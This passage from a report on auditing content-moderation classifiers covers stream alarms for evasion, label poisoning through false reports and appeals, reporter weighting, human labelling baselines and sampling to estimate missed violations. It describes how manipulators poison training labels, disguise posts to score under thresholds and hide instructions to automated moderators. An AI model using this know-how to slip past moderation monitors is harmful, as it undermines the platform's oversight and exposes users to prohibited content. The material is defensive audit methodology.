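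The obvious protection is to delete the records sooner, but this weakens detection. Chen and colleagues calculated that their best attack would take more than a year to run from one account without an alarm if a service kept each submission for 100 hours, but only about 97 days if it kept them for 24 hours. A platform can also keep fingerprints only for removed posts and those close to the threshold, which are a small part of the total, but it could not then find near-copies among posts that the classifier approved with confidence.

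Storage costs are minor by comparison. Chen and colleagues estimated that, at 2019 prices, storing a 100-hour history would cost at most 14 cents a month for a customer who sent pictures continuously.

### Watching the whole stream

A platform can watch for some changes without storing anything about individuals. It counts how many posts fall into each band of classifier scores and compares today's counts with those of a normal period. One common measure is the total variation distance,

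D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of today's posts in band i and qᵢ is the usual share. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose users of the example platform rewrite 500 posts a day that the classifier would have removed, and every rewrite scores just under the 0.70 threshold.

| Score | Usual posts per day | With 500 evasions |
|---|---|---|
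| Below 0.10 | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 44,020 | 44,020 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.70 and above | 10,980 | 10,480 |

The distance D is only 0.0005, and a holiday or a big news story could easily move it further. But the number of posts just under the threshold rises by 10 percent, so that band is worth monitoring separately. Many attempts stop there because a manipulator who sees only the decision has no reason to continue after the post passes. If a disguise lowers the score to 0.05 instead, it adds 500 posts to a band of 940,000, and neither measure would show it. The band just under the threshold also moves whenever the platform changes the threshold.

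Small increases are easier to detect if they accumulate. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up how far each day's count exceeds the normal level:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the count on day t, μ is the normal count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. For example, μ might be 5,000 posts, with a daily standard deviation of 200, k = 100 and h = 1,000. If the count rises by 500, C grows by about 400 a day and passes the limit on the third day. If the count rises by only 200, C usually takes ten or eleven days. An alarm that went off whenever a day's count passed 5,600 would go off on about one day in 44 during the smaller rise.

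With these settings, a false alarm happens about once every two and a half years if the days vary independently. Real traffic follows weekly and seasonal patterns, so the platform has to correct for them first. CUSUM is slow to detect a rise smaller than its allowance, and a rise of 50 posts a day would typically go unnoticed for over four months. It also misses manipulation that was already under way when the platform measured the normal level. If the platform keeps updating that level from recent days, a slow increase in manipulation raises the level too.

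A third signal is the number of user reports about approved posts that turn out to be correct. Suppose viewers correctly report 5 percent of the example platform's 1,000 daily misses, giving 50 confirmed reports. If manipulation adds 400 misses that the public sees, the number rises to about 70, but it stays at 50 if those posts are in closed groups where nobody reports them. Confirmed reports are more useful than total reports because a campaign of false reports can raise the total without any additional misses.

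Bursztein describes an anomaly alarm that worked against abuse Google had not foreseen. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, people tried to mine it on Google's cloud service through free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Mining uses a computer's resources so differently from normal work that Google's monitoring showed a sharp change. Evasion is harder to detect this way, because people alter a post to make it score like a permitted one.

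A stream alarm doesn't identify the accounts responsible, and a new classifier version or a supplier's change to its scores can set it off. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes dividing time into intervals and measuring how far each one departs from what is expected, without using account identities. Once these measurements are final, the method checks which accounts were repeatedly active in the distorted intervals. Because the accounts play no part in choosing the intervals, an investigator can't pick intervals that incriminate an account they already suspect.

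For example, suppose 5 of 100 intervals are distorted, and an account was active in 10, including all 5. If its 10 intervals were picked at random, the probability of including all 5 would be about 1 in 300,000. That is persuasive for one account, but among a million accounts with the same level of activity, about three would do this by chance. In practice, more would, because people come online for the same events. According to the paper, aggregate evidence does not establish coordination or intent, and repeated participation alone is not suspicious.

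### False reports and dishonest appeals

The false "not spam" reports in Gmail were one way to poison a classifier's training labels. Attackers can also poison labels through votes on whether a post is acceptable or a warning was fair, if the platform trains on those votes.

Appeals can corrupt training labels even when people review every appeal. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant 2 percent of appeals against correct removals. A group that appeals 5,000 correct removals will win about 100. If each successful appeal becomes a "permitted" label, the group adds about 100 false labels to the training data, even though reviewers make mistakes on its appeals no more often than on anyone else's.

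False reports against permitted posts mainly cause wrongful removals. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the CNN app's ranking, and how black-market sellers discuss using such complaints against competitors. He advises against letting reports trigger a penalty directly. False reports also help people who post prohibited material by taking up reviewers' time and giving the platform a reason to trust genuine reports less.

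### Limiting and weighting what users report

The simplest defence is to stop a few people from supplying most of the labels. Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report less weight. If every report from an account counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the total can never exceed

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10.

An account that files 5,000 reports therefore counts for no more than ten. But 500 accounts that file ten reports each still count for about 3,260, so the platform should also apply the limit to linked groups of accounts.

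It can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. If trained reviewers have checked n of a person's reports and agreed with c of them, one possible weight is

w = (c + 1) / (n + 5).

A new reporter starts with a weight of 0.20. Someone with 18 correct reports out of 20 has a weight of 0.76, and someone with 2 out of 20 has 0.12. The added constants prevent a reporter from gaining a high weight through one lucky report, and reduce the benefit of opening new accounts.

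The reviewers should check a random sample of reports and judge them without seeing the classifier's score. If the platform counted a report as correct whenever the classifier agreed, it would give the lowest weight to the people who find the classifier's misses. A patient manipulator can earn a good record by reporting obvious spam, then use that record to vouch for fraudulent advertisements. Keeping a separate weight for each kind of content makes this harder and also protects honest people who know one subject well but misjudge others.

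### Finding false labels in the training data

Weights only reduce the effect of false labels. To find them, the platform can have trained reviewers judge a random sample of posts that users have already labelled, and compare the two sets of answers. Some disagreement is normal, but the platform should investigate if the rate is much higher for one kind of content or for labels from one group of accounts.

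The sampling has to be detailed enough to find a narrow attack. Suppose 100,000 user labels include 50 false ones, all on a single kind of fraudulent advertisement. A random sample of 1,000 labels has about a 61 percent chance of containing none of them. If the platform has 500 labels for that kind of advertisement and samples 100, it should find about ten false ones. The platform needs a separate sample for each kind of content that someone has a strong reason to protect.

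Another approach, which Bursztein recommends, is to run the new classifier on live traffic alongside the old one, without letting it act, and compare the results. The most useful posts to review are those that the old classifier removed and the new one would approve. Many will be corrections of the old classifier's mistakes. But if 45 of them advertise the same fraud, reviewers should look at the training examples most similar to those advertisements and at who labelled them.

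They can test a suspicion by retraining the classifier without the labels from a particular group of accounts, G. For a post x, the effect of those labels is

Δ(x) = s₋G(x) − s(x),

where s(x) is the score from the new classifier and s₋G(x) is the score after retraining without G. If a fraudulent advertisement goes from 0.20 back up to 0.85, the group's labels probably caused the change. Scores also vary a little whenever a model is retrained, so the platform should remove random groups of the same size for comparison. Retraining is expensive, which limits how many groups it can test. The test also works poorly if the false labels come from many separate groups, since removing one leaves the others in place. Even a clear result shows only what the labels did, because honest people who misunderstood a rule could have the same effect.

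The last check is an evaluation set that user feedback does not affect. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset and recommends that a new classifier be required to classify it accurately before it goes live. Reports and appeals should not determine its labels, and users should not be able to influence which items it contains. For instance, if a platform added every widely reported post, organised reporters would have some control over the test.

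A golden dataset also needs enough examples of each kind of violation. On the example platform, 50 of every 10,000 prohibited posts advertise this fraud, so 1,000 prohibited posts chosen at random would include only about five. A classifier that approved all five could still easily pass on its overall score. If the dataset had 100 examples of the fraud and a separate minimum score for them, the same classifier would fail. The dataset also goes out of date as new kinds of fraud appear, so the platform has to keep adding random samples of posts from its traffic, labeled by trained reviewers.

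## Building a human-labelled baseline

To measure a classifier's miss rate, an auditor needs a human-labelled baseline, which is a set of posts that trained people have judged under the written policy. When violations are rare, even careful labellers make enough mistakes to distort the measured miss rate severalfold.

### One policy, one codebook

The auditor should choose one dated version of the policy and have every labeller use it until the audit ends, because changing the policy can change the labels. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled 265 images under changing combinations of rules, such as a medical policy that permits some nudity and a family policy that blocks it. All but three of the images were acceptable under one combination and prohibited under another. The researchers chose images near the boundaries, so most ordinary posts would keep their labels,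 but an audit has to label borderline posts too.

Their labelling method is also useful. They had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and then applied each policy to those facts as a fixed rule. If human labellers record facts in the same way, an auditor can work out the labels under a new policy without showing anyone the images again. This is harder for text, because deciding whether a remark is a threat takes judgement.

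A written policy doesn't settle every case, so labellers also need a codebook of decisions on difficult ones. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) wrote one for ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they released in September 2026. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 posts using Bluesky's definitions, then reviewed their disagreements and wrote rules for matters such as artistic nudity, figurative talk of violence and political criticism. They refined the rules after labelling the first 1,000 posts of the full set. An auditor who changes the codebook midway should recheck the posts already labelled.

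### What the labellers see

Labellers should see each post as it appeared on users' screens, because the policy concerns what readers see and understand. They also need the stored content, with invisible characters and hidden passages marked. Look-alike letters are hard to spot on the screen, and an instruction to an automated moderator may not appear there. Labellers should decide whether the post breaks the policy before recording signs of manipulation, or a harmless joke in strange lettering may start to look like a violation.

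The ModerationBench labellers judged text and images together but did not see the surrounding conversation or follow any links. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem for rudeness, because a reply's meaning can depend on the comment before it. A platform can show its labellers the whole thread and other posts the same account made around that time. If the thread makes a remark threatening and the classifier does not flag it, the post counts as a miss, even if the classifier received only the remark.

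The auditor should hide the classifier's score and decision, and any user reports, from labellers, who may read a post less carefully if they know the classifier approved it. When Song and colleagues had people check their labels, those who judged the images blind agreed with the official labels 88 to 90 percent of the time, while a separate check of data quality passed 95 percent. The gap is consistent with people being more likely to accept an answer they have seen, but the tasks were different, so it may have other causes.

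### Two labellers and an adjudicator

Two people should label each item without consulting each other, and a more expert person should decide when they disagree. The auditor should keep the original labels, because measuring agreement requires them. The ModerationBench labellers disagreed about 31 of 1,000 random Bluesky posts. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third researcher decided the other 10. They disagreed about 163 of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, and most of their disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats.

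Some posts remain ambiguous even after a third opinion. Majumdar and colleagues took posts on which two language models disagreed and asked two people which model had made the better decision. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two people agreed only 40 percent of the time.

Labellers should mark a post as ambiguous when the rules don't clearly permit or prohibit it, and note which rule is unclear. The auditor can then calculate the miss rate with and without the ambiguous posts. Suppose a sample contains 200 clearly prohibited posts, of which the classifier approved 20, and 20 ambiguous posts, of which it approved 15. The miss rate is 10 percent if the ambiguous posts count as permitted and about 16 percent (35 of 220) if they count as prohibited. A labeller who doesn't understand a post should pass it to someone who does instead of marking it as ambiguous.

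### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two labellers will agree on most posts by chance if they both call nearly everything permitted. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, labellers A and B judge the same 200 posts.

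| | B: prohibited | B: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prohibited | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: permitted | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 180 of 200 posts, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. Each labels a quarter of the posts prohibited, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.625. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.73.

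Now suppose violations are rarer. Both labellers call the same 2 posts prohibited, each calls 10 more prohibited that the other permits, and both permit the remaining 178. They still agree on 90 percent of the posts, but kappa is only 0.11, because they would agree on almost 89 percent by chance.

Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for ModerationBench, which is high for such a subjective task. But the published counts show that this figure covers all 4,000 posts, about 30 percent of which the researchers judged unsafe. They judged only 27 of the random posts (2.7 percent) unsafe, fewer than the 31 on which they had disagreed. Kappa for the random posts alone works out at no more than about 0.62, and would be about 0.42 if half of the disputed posts ended up as unsafe. Violations are even rarer among approved posts, where an auditor would look for misses.

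Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. Two people who don't know a slang term can agree that a threat using it is harmless.

### Why disguised posts are harder to label

A disguised post is meant to be clear to its intended readers, and a labeller usually isn't one of them. Someone outside a group may take the group's code word literally, as the classifier does. A second labeller with the same background will probably make the same mistake, so the two labels agree and the post never reaches an adjudicator.

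The resulting undercount is worst for coded posts, which an audit for manipulation most needs to find. Suppose a platform approves 800 openly prohibited posts and 200 coded ones, and its labellers recognise 95 percent of the open posts but only half of the coded ones. They find 860 in total, 760 open and 100 coded. If the number of coded posts doubles, they find 960. The audit then shows a 12 percent rise in misses, when the true rise is 20 percent.

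Labellers with specialist knowledge of a language or community miss fewer violations and wrongly flag fewer harmless posts. They may recognise an ordinary word as code for a drug, or know that members of a group use an apparent slur among themselves as a friendly greeting. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* links poor knowledge of language and context to both under-enforcement and over-enforcement. Checks by native speakers matter even for deliberately simple sentences, and ruled out about 17 percent of them in the Southeast Asian tests described earlier.

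The auditor should assign posts to labellers who know the dialect as well as the language, and ask them to note which clue revealed the meaning so that an adjudicator can check it. Labellers who are told to look for coded language may find it where there is none, so the auditor should also give them innocent posts that contain the same words.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 0.1 percent of approved posts are prohibited, and labellers catch 95 percent of these while wrongly marking 0.5 percent of permitted posts. The table shows the results for 100,000 approved posts when one person reads each post, and when a second person also reads every post marked as prohibited.

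| | Actual number | Marked after one reading | Still marked after a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited posts | 100 | 95 | about 90 |
| Permitted posts | 99,900 | about 500 | 2 or 3 |
| Total marked | – | about 595 | about 93 |
| Reported share | 0.1% | 0.59% | 0.09% |

After one reading, the audit gives a figure of about 0.6 percent, six times the true figure, because five out of six marked posts are permitted. A platform that relied on this figure might mistake labelling errors for a serious manipulation problem.

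The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from disease screening, tries to remove the error by calculation. If q is the share of posts that labellers mark as prohibited, s the share of prohibited posts that they catch and f the share of permitted posts that they wrongly mark, the estimated true share is

(q − f) / (s − f).

Here it gives (0.5945 − 0.5) / (95 − 0.5), with every figure in percent, which is 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The correction works only because the example supplies the labellers' error rates. If f were really 0.4 percent and the auditor observed the same q, the corrected share would be 0.21 percent, about twice as high. If f were 0.6 percent, the corrected share would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. An error in s matters far less. Lowering s from 95 to 85 percent changes the result only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent.

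The labellers' false-positive rate, f, is hard to measure precisely enough. An auditor could give the labellers 2,000 posts known to be permitted and find that they wrongly mark 10, or 0.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.92 percent, so the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 0.37 percent. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 points on either side would take about 76,000 known permitted posts. Even then, the corrected share could be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.15 percent, and that range does not include sampling error in the audit sample.

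Rereading only the posts that the first labeller marked as prohibited is a better use of the labellers' time than rereading all 100,000. It takes about 595 extra readings and removes almost all the wrong marks. Rereading every post would also recover most of the five prohibited posts that the first labeller missed, but it would take 100,000 extra readings and produce about 500 new wrong marks for someone to resolve. Labelling every post twice makes more sense for a smaller sample with a high proportion of violations.

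The figures in the last column assume that the two labellers make independent mistakes. If a confusing rule or an unfamiliar dialect leads the second labeller to repeat 20 percent of the first's wrong marks, about 100 permitted posts remain marked as violations and the audit's figure is 0.19 percent. The second labeller should also receive some unmarked posts, without knowing which they are, or they will expect every post to be a violation. An adjudicator should examine the posts the two disagree on, since a few are real violations that the second labeller missed.

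### What the Bluesky baseline showed

Majumdar and colleagues used their labels to compare several models with Bluesky's moderation, which combines automated image checks with human moderators. The models received the definitions, the reasons behind the policy and the detailed rules. The table shows results for the 1,000 random posts, and F1 scores for 1,000 unmoderated posts chosen because they closely resembled moderated ones.

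| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, similar posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Bluesky's moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Bluesky was right about every random post it flagged but caught only about one in eight of the unsafe ones. The language models caught at least half, but many of their flags were wrong. They did better on the similar posts partly because 34.6 percent of those were unsafe, which makes high precision easier. Bluesky has a zero in the last column because the researchers chose posts it had not moderated.

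The random sample contains only 27 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by almost 4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from roughly 48 to 81 percent, so the results can't establish that Gemini catches more unsafe posts than GPT-5.6. A few wrong labels could also change the models' ranking. The researchers labelled the posts themselves and acknowledge that they had no expert moderators, which matters most for politics and other subjective topics.

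Of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers labelled 837 unsafe. Some of the other 163 may have been flagged wrongly, but Bluesky's moderators may also have had context that the researchers lacked.

### Language models as labellers

Labelling 100,000 posts by hand is expensive, and a language model can do it for far less. Yue compared such labels with human ones in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026), using 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Most comments had four raters, and Yue counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did.

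Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, but 51 percent of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, judged against the others, wrongly flagged 6 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. To test whether the word itself raised the flag rate, Yue changed "you" to "they" in a sample of clearly non-toxic replies deep in their threads. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4 to 19.5 percent. Changing "they" to "you" in other replies raised it from 9.8 to 14.6 percent.

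The same pattern appeared in comments that no rater had objected to in any way, which makes it less likely that the model was noticing rudeness the raters had missed. Haiku flagged 8 percent of these comments when they didn't contain "you" and 43 percent when they had four or more. All seven language models in the study had this bias. Even when Yue made them flag only as many comments as the raters had, they flagged non-toxic comments with four or more of these words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

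The bias can reverse a conclusion. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of replies according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, because people address each other more often deep in a thread. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the distortion worse. An auditor who used such labels to compare a classifier's misses in public announcements and in conversations could make a similar mistake.

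Kappa would not reveal a false trend. Yue proves that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could still report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. A correction that divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, as Rogan–Gladen does, raised Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points. It assumes that error rates are the same for all content, but Haiku's errors were concentrated in replies.

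The human labels here came from a crowd vote on toxicity rather than from trained moderators applying a platform's policy, so the size of the bias may differ when measured against such moderators. On four other forums, where Haiku received questions written for each forum, the word "you" raised its rate of wrong flags by 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 17 on the news comments.

Model labels are still useful if people check a random sample of them. Yue's method uses the model to predict every label and to choose which comments people should read, then corrects the predictions with the human labels. For the share of prohibited posts among N approved ones, the same kind of estimate is

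(1/N) × [Σ pᵢ + Σ (Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ].

The first sum covers all the posts, and pᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that post i is prohibited. The second covers only the posts that people label, where Zᵢ is 1 for prohibited and 0 for permitted, and πᵢ is the probability that the auditor selected that post. If the model's estimates average 2.0 percent and the weighted comparison shows they are 1.9 points too high, the corrected share is 0.1 percent. On average, the correction removes the model's bias however inaccurate the model is, but an inaccurate model makes the result less precise. Any bias in the human labels remains. In Yue's simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

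### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

Meta claims that its language models make better decisions than the people they replace. In a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, it says that in its latest tests the models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10 percent more actual violations. To get these figures, Meta must have had a baseline that defined mistakes and violations, but it has published very little about that baseline.

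Meta wrote in March 2026 that before using a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If the 13 percent figure comes from the same procedure, a mistake is a decision those reviewers would not have made. Meta has not confirmed this or published the accuracy benchmarks it says each model must meet. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) adds that the available accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests or which languages they covered, and that no independent party has verified the results.

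In its main announcement that month, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) reported that its systems caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. Meta described these as early tests and did not give the number of posts or explain who had labelled them. The announcement does not include the 13 and 10 percent figures.

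According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. If reviewers with the same habits also labelled the test posts, the test would score the models as correct when they repeated mistakes those reviewers share. Meta could avoid this by having people outside the review teams label the posts.

Even if the labels were perfect, the percentages would be ambiguous. Finding 10 percent more violations could mean that recall rose from 50 to 55 percent or from 80 to 88. "13 percent fewer mistakes" could refer to the number of mistakes or to their share of removals. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and the models find 990 real violations instead of 900. The models would wrongly remove 87 posts if the number of mistakes fell by 13 percent, but about 94 if the share fell from 10 to 8.7 percent.

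An average can also hide worse decisions in some languages. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. If the models make 25 percent fewer mistakes than the reviewers on four fifths of the posts and 35 percent more on the remaining fifth, they make 13 percent fewer overall. Meta's claim could therefore be true even if its employees are right that the models misread posts in languages other than English.

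The employees also raise problems that an average error rate would not capture. According to Infobae, they told the Guardian that a faulty automated system affects more users because it works faster than a person, and that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can reverse a decision. An insider cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said that the models still removed harmless posts or reduced their visibility, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast change. According to heise online, others at Meta complained that the company lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies. These accounts are mostly anonymous and do not include error rates, so they can't show that the models are worse than people on average.

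The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to the March plans by urging Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Aswad and colleagues also offered to have the Board assess the systems independently. To check the 13 percent figure, an assessor would need the number of mistakes that people and models each made in each language, the labels that defined those mistakes, and the rate at which the experienced reviewers agreed with one another.

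## Estimating how much prohibited material is approved

A platform knows how many posts its classifier removed, but not how many prohibited posts it approved. The example platform removes 10,980 posts a day, 9,000 of them correctly. It could be missing 1,000 prohibited posts a day, for a recall of 90 percent, or 5,000, for a recall of 64 percent, and the removed posts would look the same either way. Confirmed user reports set a minimum for the number of misses but no maximum. To estimate the number, the auditor has to select approved posts at random with known probabilities and have people label them.

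### From labels to a miss rate

The auditor draws one random sample from the A approved posts and another from the R removed posts. If p̂ is the prohibited share of the first sample and q̂ the prohibited share of the second, the estimated number of misses is F = A × p̂, the number of prohibited posts caught is T = R × q̂, and the miss rate is

m = F / (F + T).

The share q̂ is also the estimate of precision. For either share, the 95 percent confidence interval from n random posts is approximately

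p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

Suppose labellers judge 1,000 removed posts and find 820 of them prohibited. Precision is then 82.0 percent, with an interval from 79.6 to 84.4 percent, and the classifier caught about 9,000 prohibited posts, give or take 260. Suppose also that the sample of approved posts gives 1,000 misses, give or take 200. The miss rate is 10 percent, and its standard error is

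m(1 − m) × √(c_F² + c_T²),

where c_F and c_T are the standard errors of the two counts, each divided by the count itself. They are 10.2 and 1.5 percent here, so the interval for the miss rate runs from 8.2 to 11.8 percent. Labelling every removed post would hardly narrow it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the misses.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, likewise call precision statistically simple and focus mostly on recall. They use "false negative rate" for the prohibited share of approved posts, which is 0.1 percent on the example platform, while many others use the same term for the miss rate, which is 10 percent. If a platform published the smaller number without defining it, readers who took it for the miss rate would underestimate that rate by a factor of 100.

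The auditor should also draw the sample soon after the posts appear and keep a copy. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 2 percent of posts collected from Twitter became unavailable each month. Some posts that disappear are misses that the platform removed after a complaint, so a late sample undercounts misses.

### What a simple random sample costs

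Suppose the auditor wants to know the prohibited share of approved posts to within a fifth of its value. The half-width of the interval then has to equal 0.2p, and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p, or about 96 × (1 − p) / p.

With 1,000 misses among 989,020 approved posts, n is about 95,000. The sample would contain about 96 misses, and that number determines the relative precision. Curated SQL's *Sampling and Estimating Rare Events* quotes a similar rule of thumb from YouTube: roughly 100 positive labels for a relative error of 20 percent. At a minute a post, one person would need almost 40 working weeks to label 95,000 posts. Halving the error to 10 percent would take four times as many labels.

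To interpret a margin of error, an auditor needs to know whether it is in percentage points or a percentage of the estimated rate. Sekwenz and colleagues consider Snapchat's risk assessment the best among the platforms at describing its sampling, and it gives a margin of error of ±5 percent. If that means five percentage points, 385 posts are enough, but at a miss rate of 0.1 percent, a sample that size would contain no misses about two thirds of the time. If it means 5 percent of the rate itself, Wei and colleagues calculate that the sample needs about 1.5 million posts at that rate. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, YouTube's report refers to "statistically significant samples" without giving their size, although the European Union's audit rules require auditors to justify their own sample sizes.

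For the rarest violations, a platform may be able to give only an upper limit, as Meta does for violations that people view very infrequently. Even if 95,000 approved posts contained no violations, the 3/n rule given earlier for false alarms would put the upper limit at 31 misses a day.

### Sampling by score

Most ordinary misses have scores not far below the removal threshold, so the auditor can save labels by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the approved posts into strata by classifier score and draws a separate random sample from each. Let stratum h contain N_h posts, of which people label n_h and find x_h prohibited. The estimated total number of misses is

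F = Σ N_h × x_h / n_h.

Each miss found therefore counts for N_h / n_h posts, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The squared standard error of F is

Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h,

where p_h is the prohibited share of the stratum. For a fixed total of n labels, the error is smallest when

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k, with σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

A stratum gets more labels if it is larger or if its posts are more evenly split between prohibited and permitted. Suppose the top 2 percent of the example platform's approved posts contain 600 of the 1,000 misses, the next 18 percent contain 300 and the lowest 80 percent contain 100. The products N_h σ_h are about 3,392, 7,302 and 8,895, and they add up to 19,589. An interval of ±200 misses requires a standard error of 102, so the auditor needs (19,589 / 102)² labels, or about 37,000.

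| Approved posts, by score | Posts | Misses | Labels | Misses expected in the sample | Posts that each find counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 19,780 | 600 | 6,400 | 194 | 3.1 |
| Next 18% | 178,024 | 300 | 13,800 | 23 | 12.9 |
| Lowest 80% | 791,216 | 100 | 16,800 | 2 | 47.1 |

This is about 60 percent fewer labels than the simple random sample needs for the same precision. The lowest stratum still gets the most labels because it is the largest, but people read only 2 percent of its posts, compared with 32 percent of the top stratum. Posts marked as prohibited in the lowest stratum need a second reading, because if labellers wrongly marked 0.5 percent of permitted posts, they would add about 84 false finds to the 2 real ones.

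The allocation formula requires rates that the auditor does not yet know. Wei and colleagues estimate them from a small pilot sample in each stratum, then distribute the remaining labels. To compute the estimates, they add one imaginary prohibited post and one imaginary permitted post to each pilot sample. Otherwise, a sample with no prohibited posts would give σ_h = 0, and the formula would assign that stratum no more labels.

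In a simulation with 1.7 million news comments, the best choices of strata and allocation reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. The researchers then applied the method to personal attacks on six Reddit forums and calculated savings of 15 to 42 percent, even though the classifier that sorted the comments had been trained on a different forum. Their recall estimates ranged from at most 9.9 percent on r/politics to at most 83.6 percent on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because they had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack.

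The confidence intervals in that study look much too narrow. The r/legaladvice estimate comes from 400 labelled comments, of which six (1.5 percent) were attacks. Wei and colleagues give an interval for recall of 81.4 to 86.0 percent. With six attacks in a simple random sample of 400, the interval would run from about 70 to 93 percent, and stratifying could narrow it only modestly. The method is sound, but 400 labels are too few to estimate recall that precisely for a rare violation.

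### When evasion lowers the scores

Stratifying by score reduces the number of labels needed because the classifier's scores indicate where its misses are. Successful evasion undermines this by giving prohibited posts the scores of harmless ones. The misses that auditors looking for manipulation most need to count may therefore be among the posts that an efficient audit samples least.

Suppose manipulation adds 500 misses to the example platform, all in the lowest 80 percent of scores, so that this stratum contains 600 misses instead of 100. The 16,800 labels in the table should then include about 13 of them instead of 2, which is a clear signal. Each miss found still represents 47 posts, so finding 13 gives an estimate of about 610 misses, with an interval from roughly 330 to 1,050.

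An auditor who regarded the lowest-scoring stratum as safe might label only 1,000 of its posts. That sample would contain 0.76 prohibited posts on average, and there is a 47 percent chance that it would contain none. In that case the audit would report about 900 misses when the true number is 1,500. Worse, the standard formula would give the stratum an error of zero. A more realistic upper limit for the stratum is 3/1,000 of its posts, or about 2,400 misses. If the sample contained one prohibited post, that post would count for 791 and almost double the estimate.

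Some platforms sample by score without dividing posts into strata. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube uses importance sampling, which selects likely violations more often and corrects for this afterwards. Dobi and colleagues give the weight that Pinterest assigns to a post with C views and risk score s:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly a post's views and score affect its chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a post that scores 0.90 is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample as one that has the same number of views but scores 0.01. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, whatever its score. By sampling low-scoring posts less often, Pinterest gets 6 to 11 times as many violations in its samples as it would by weighting posts by views alone.

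In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues reduced the risk score's ability to separate violating from permitted content, first moderately and then severely. The estimates stayed correct on average, with a bias below 0.3 percent, but the confidence intervals became 27 and 63 percent wider, respectively. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9 to 0.8 percent, while a standard measure of effective sample size barely changed, so an auditor should also track the number of violations found. The simulation weakened the score for violations in general. Evasion that gives one group of posts the lowest scores could reduce precision more, because each of those posts would be unlikely to enter the sample but heavily weighted if it did.

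Relying more on the score increases the risk. In the same simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46 percent, and raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15 percent. But at 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1.

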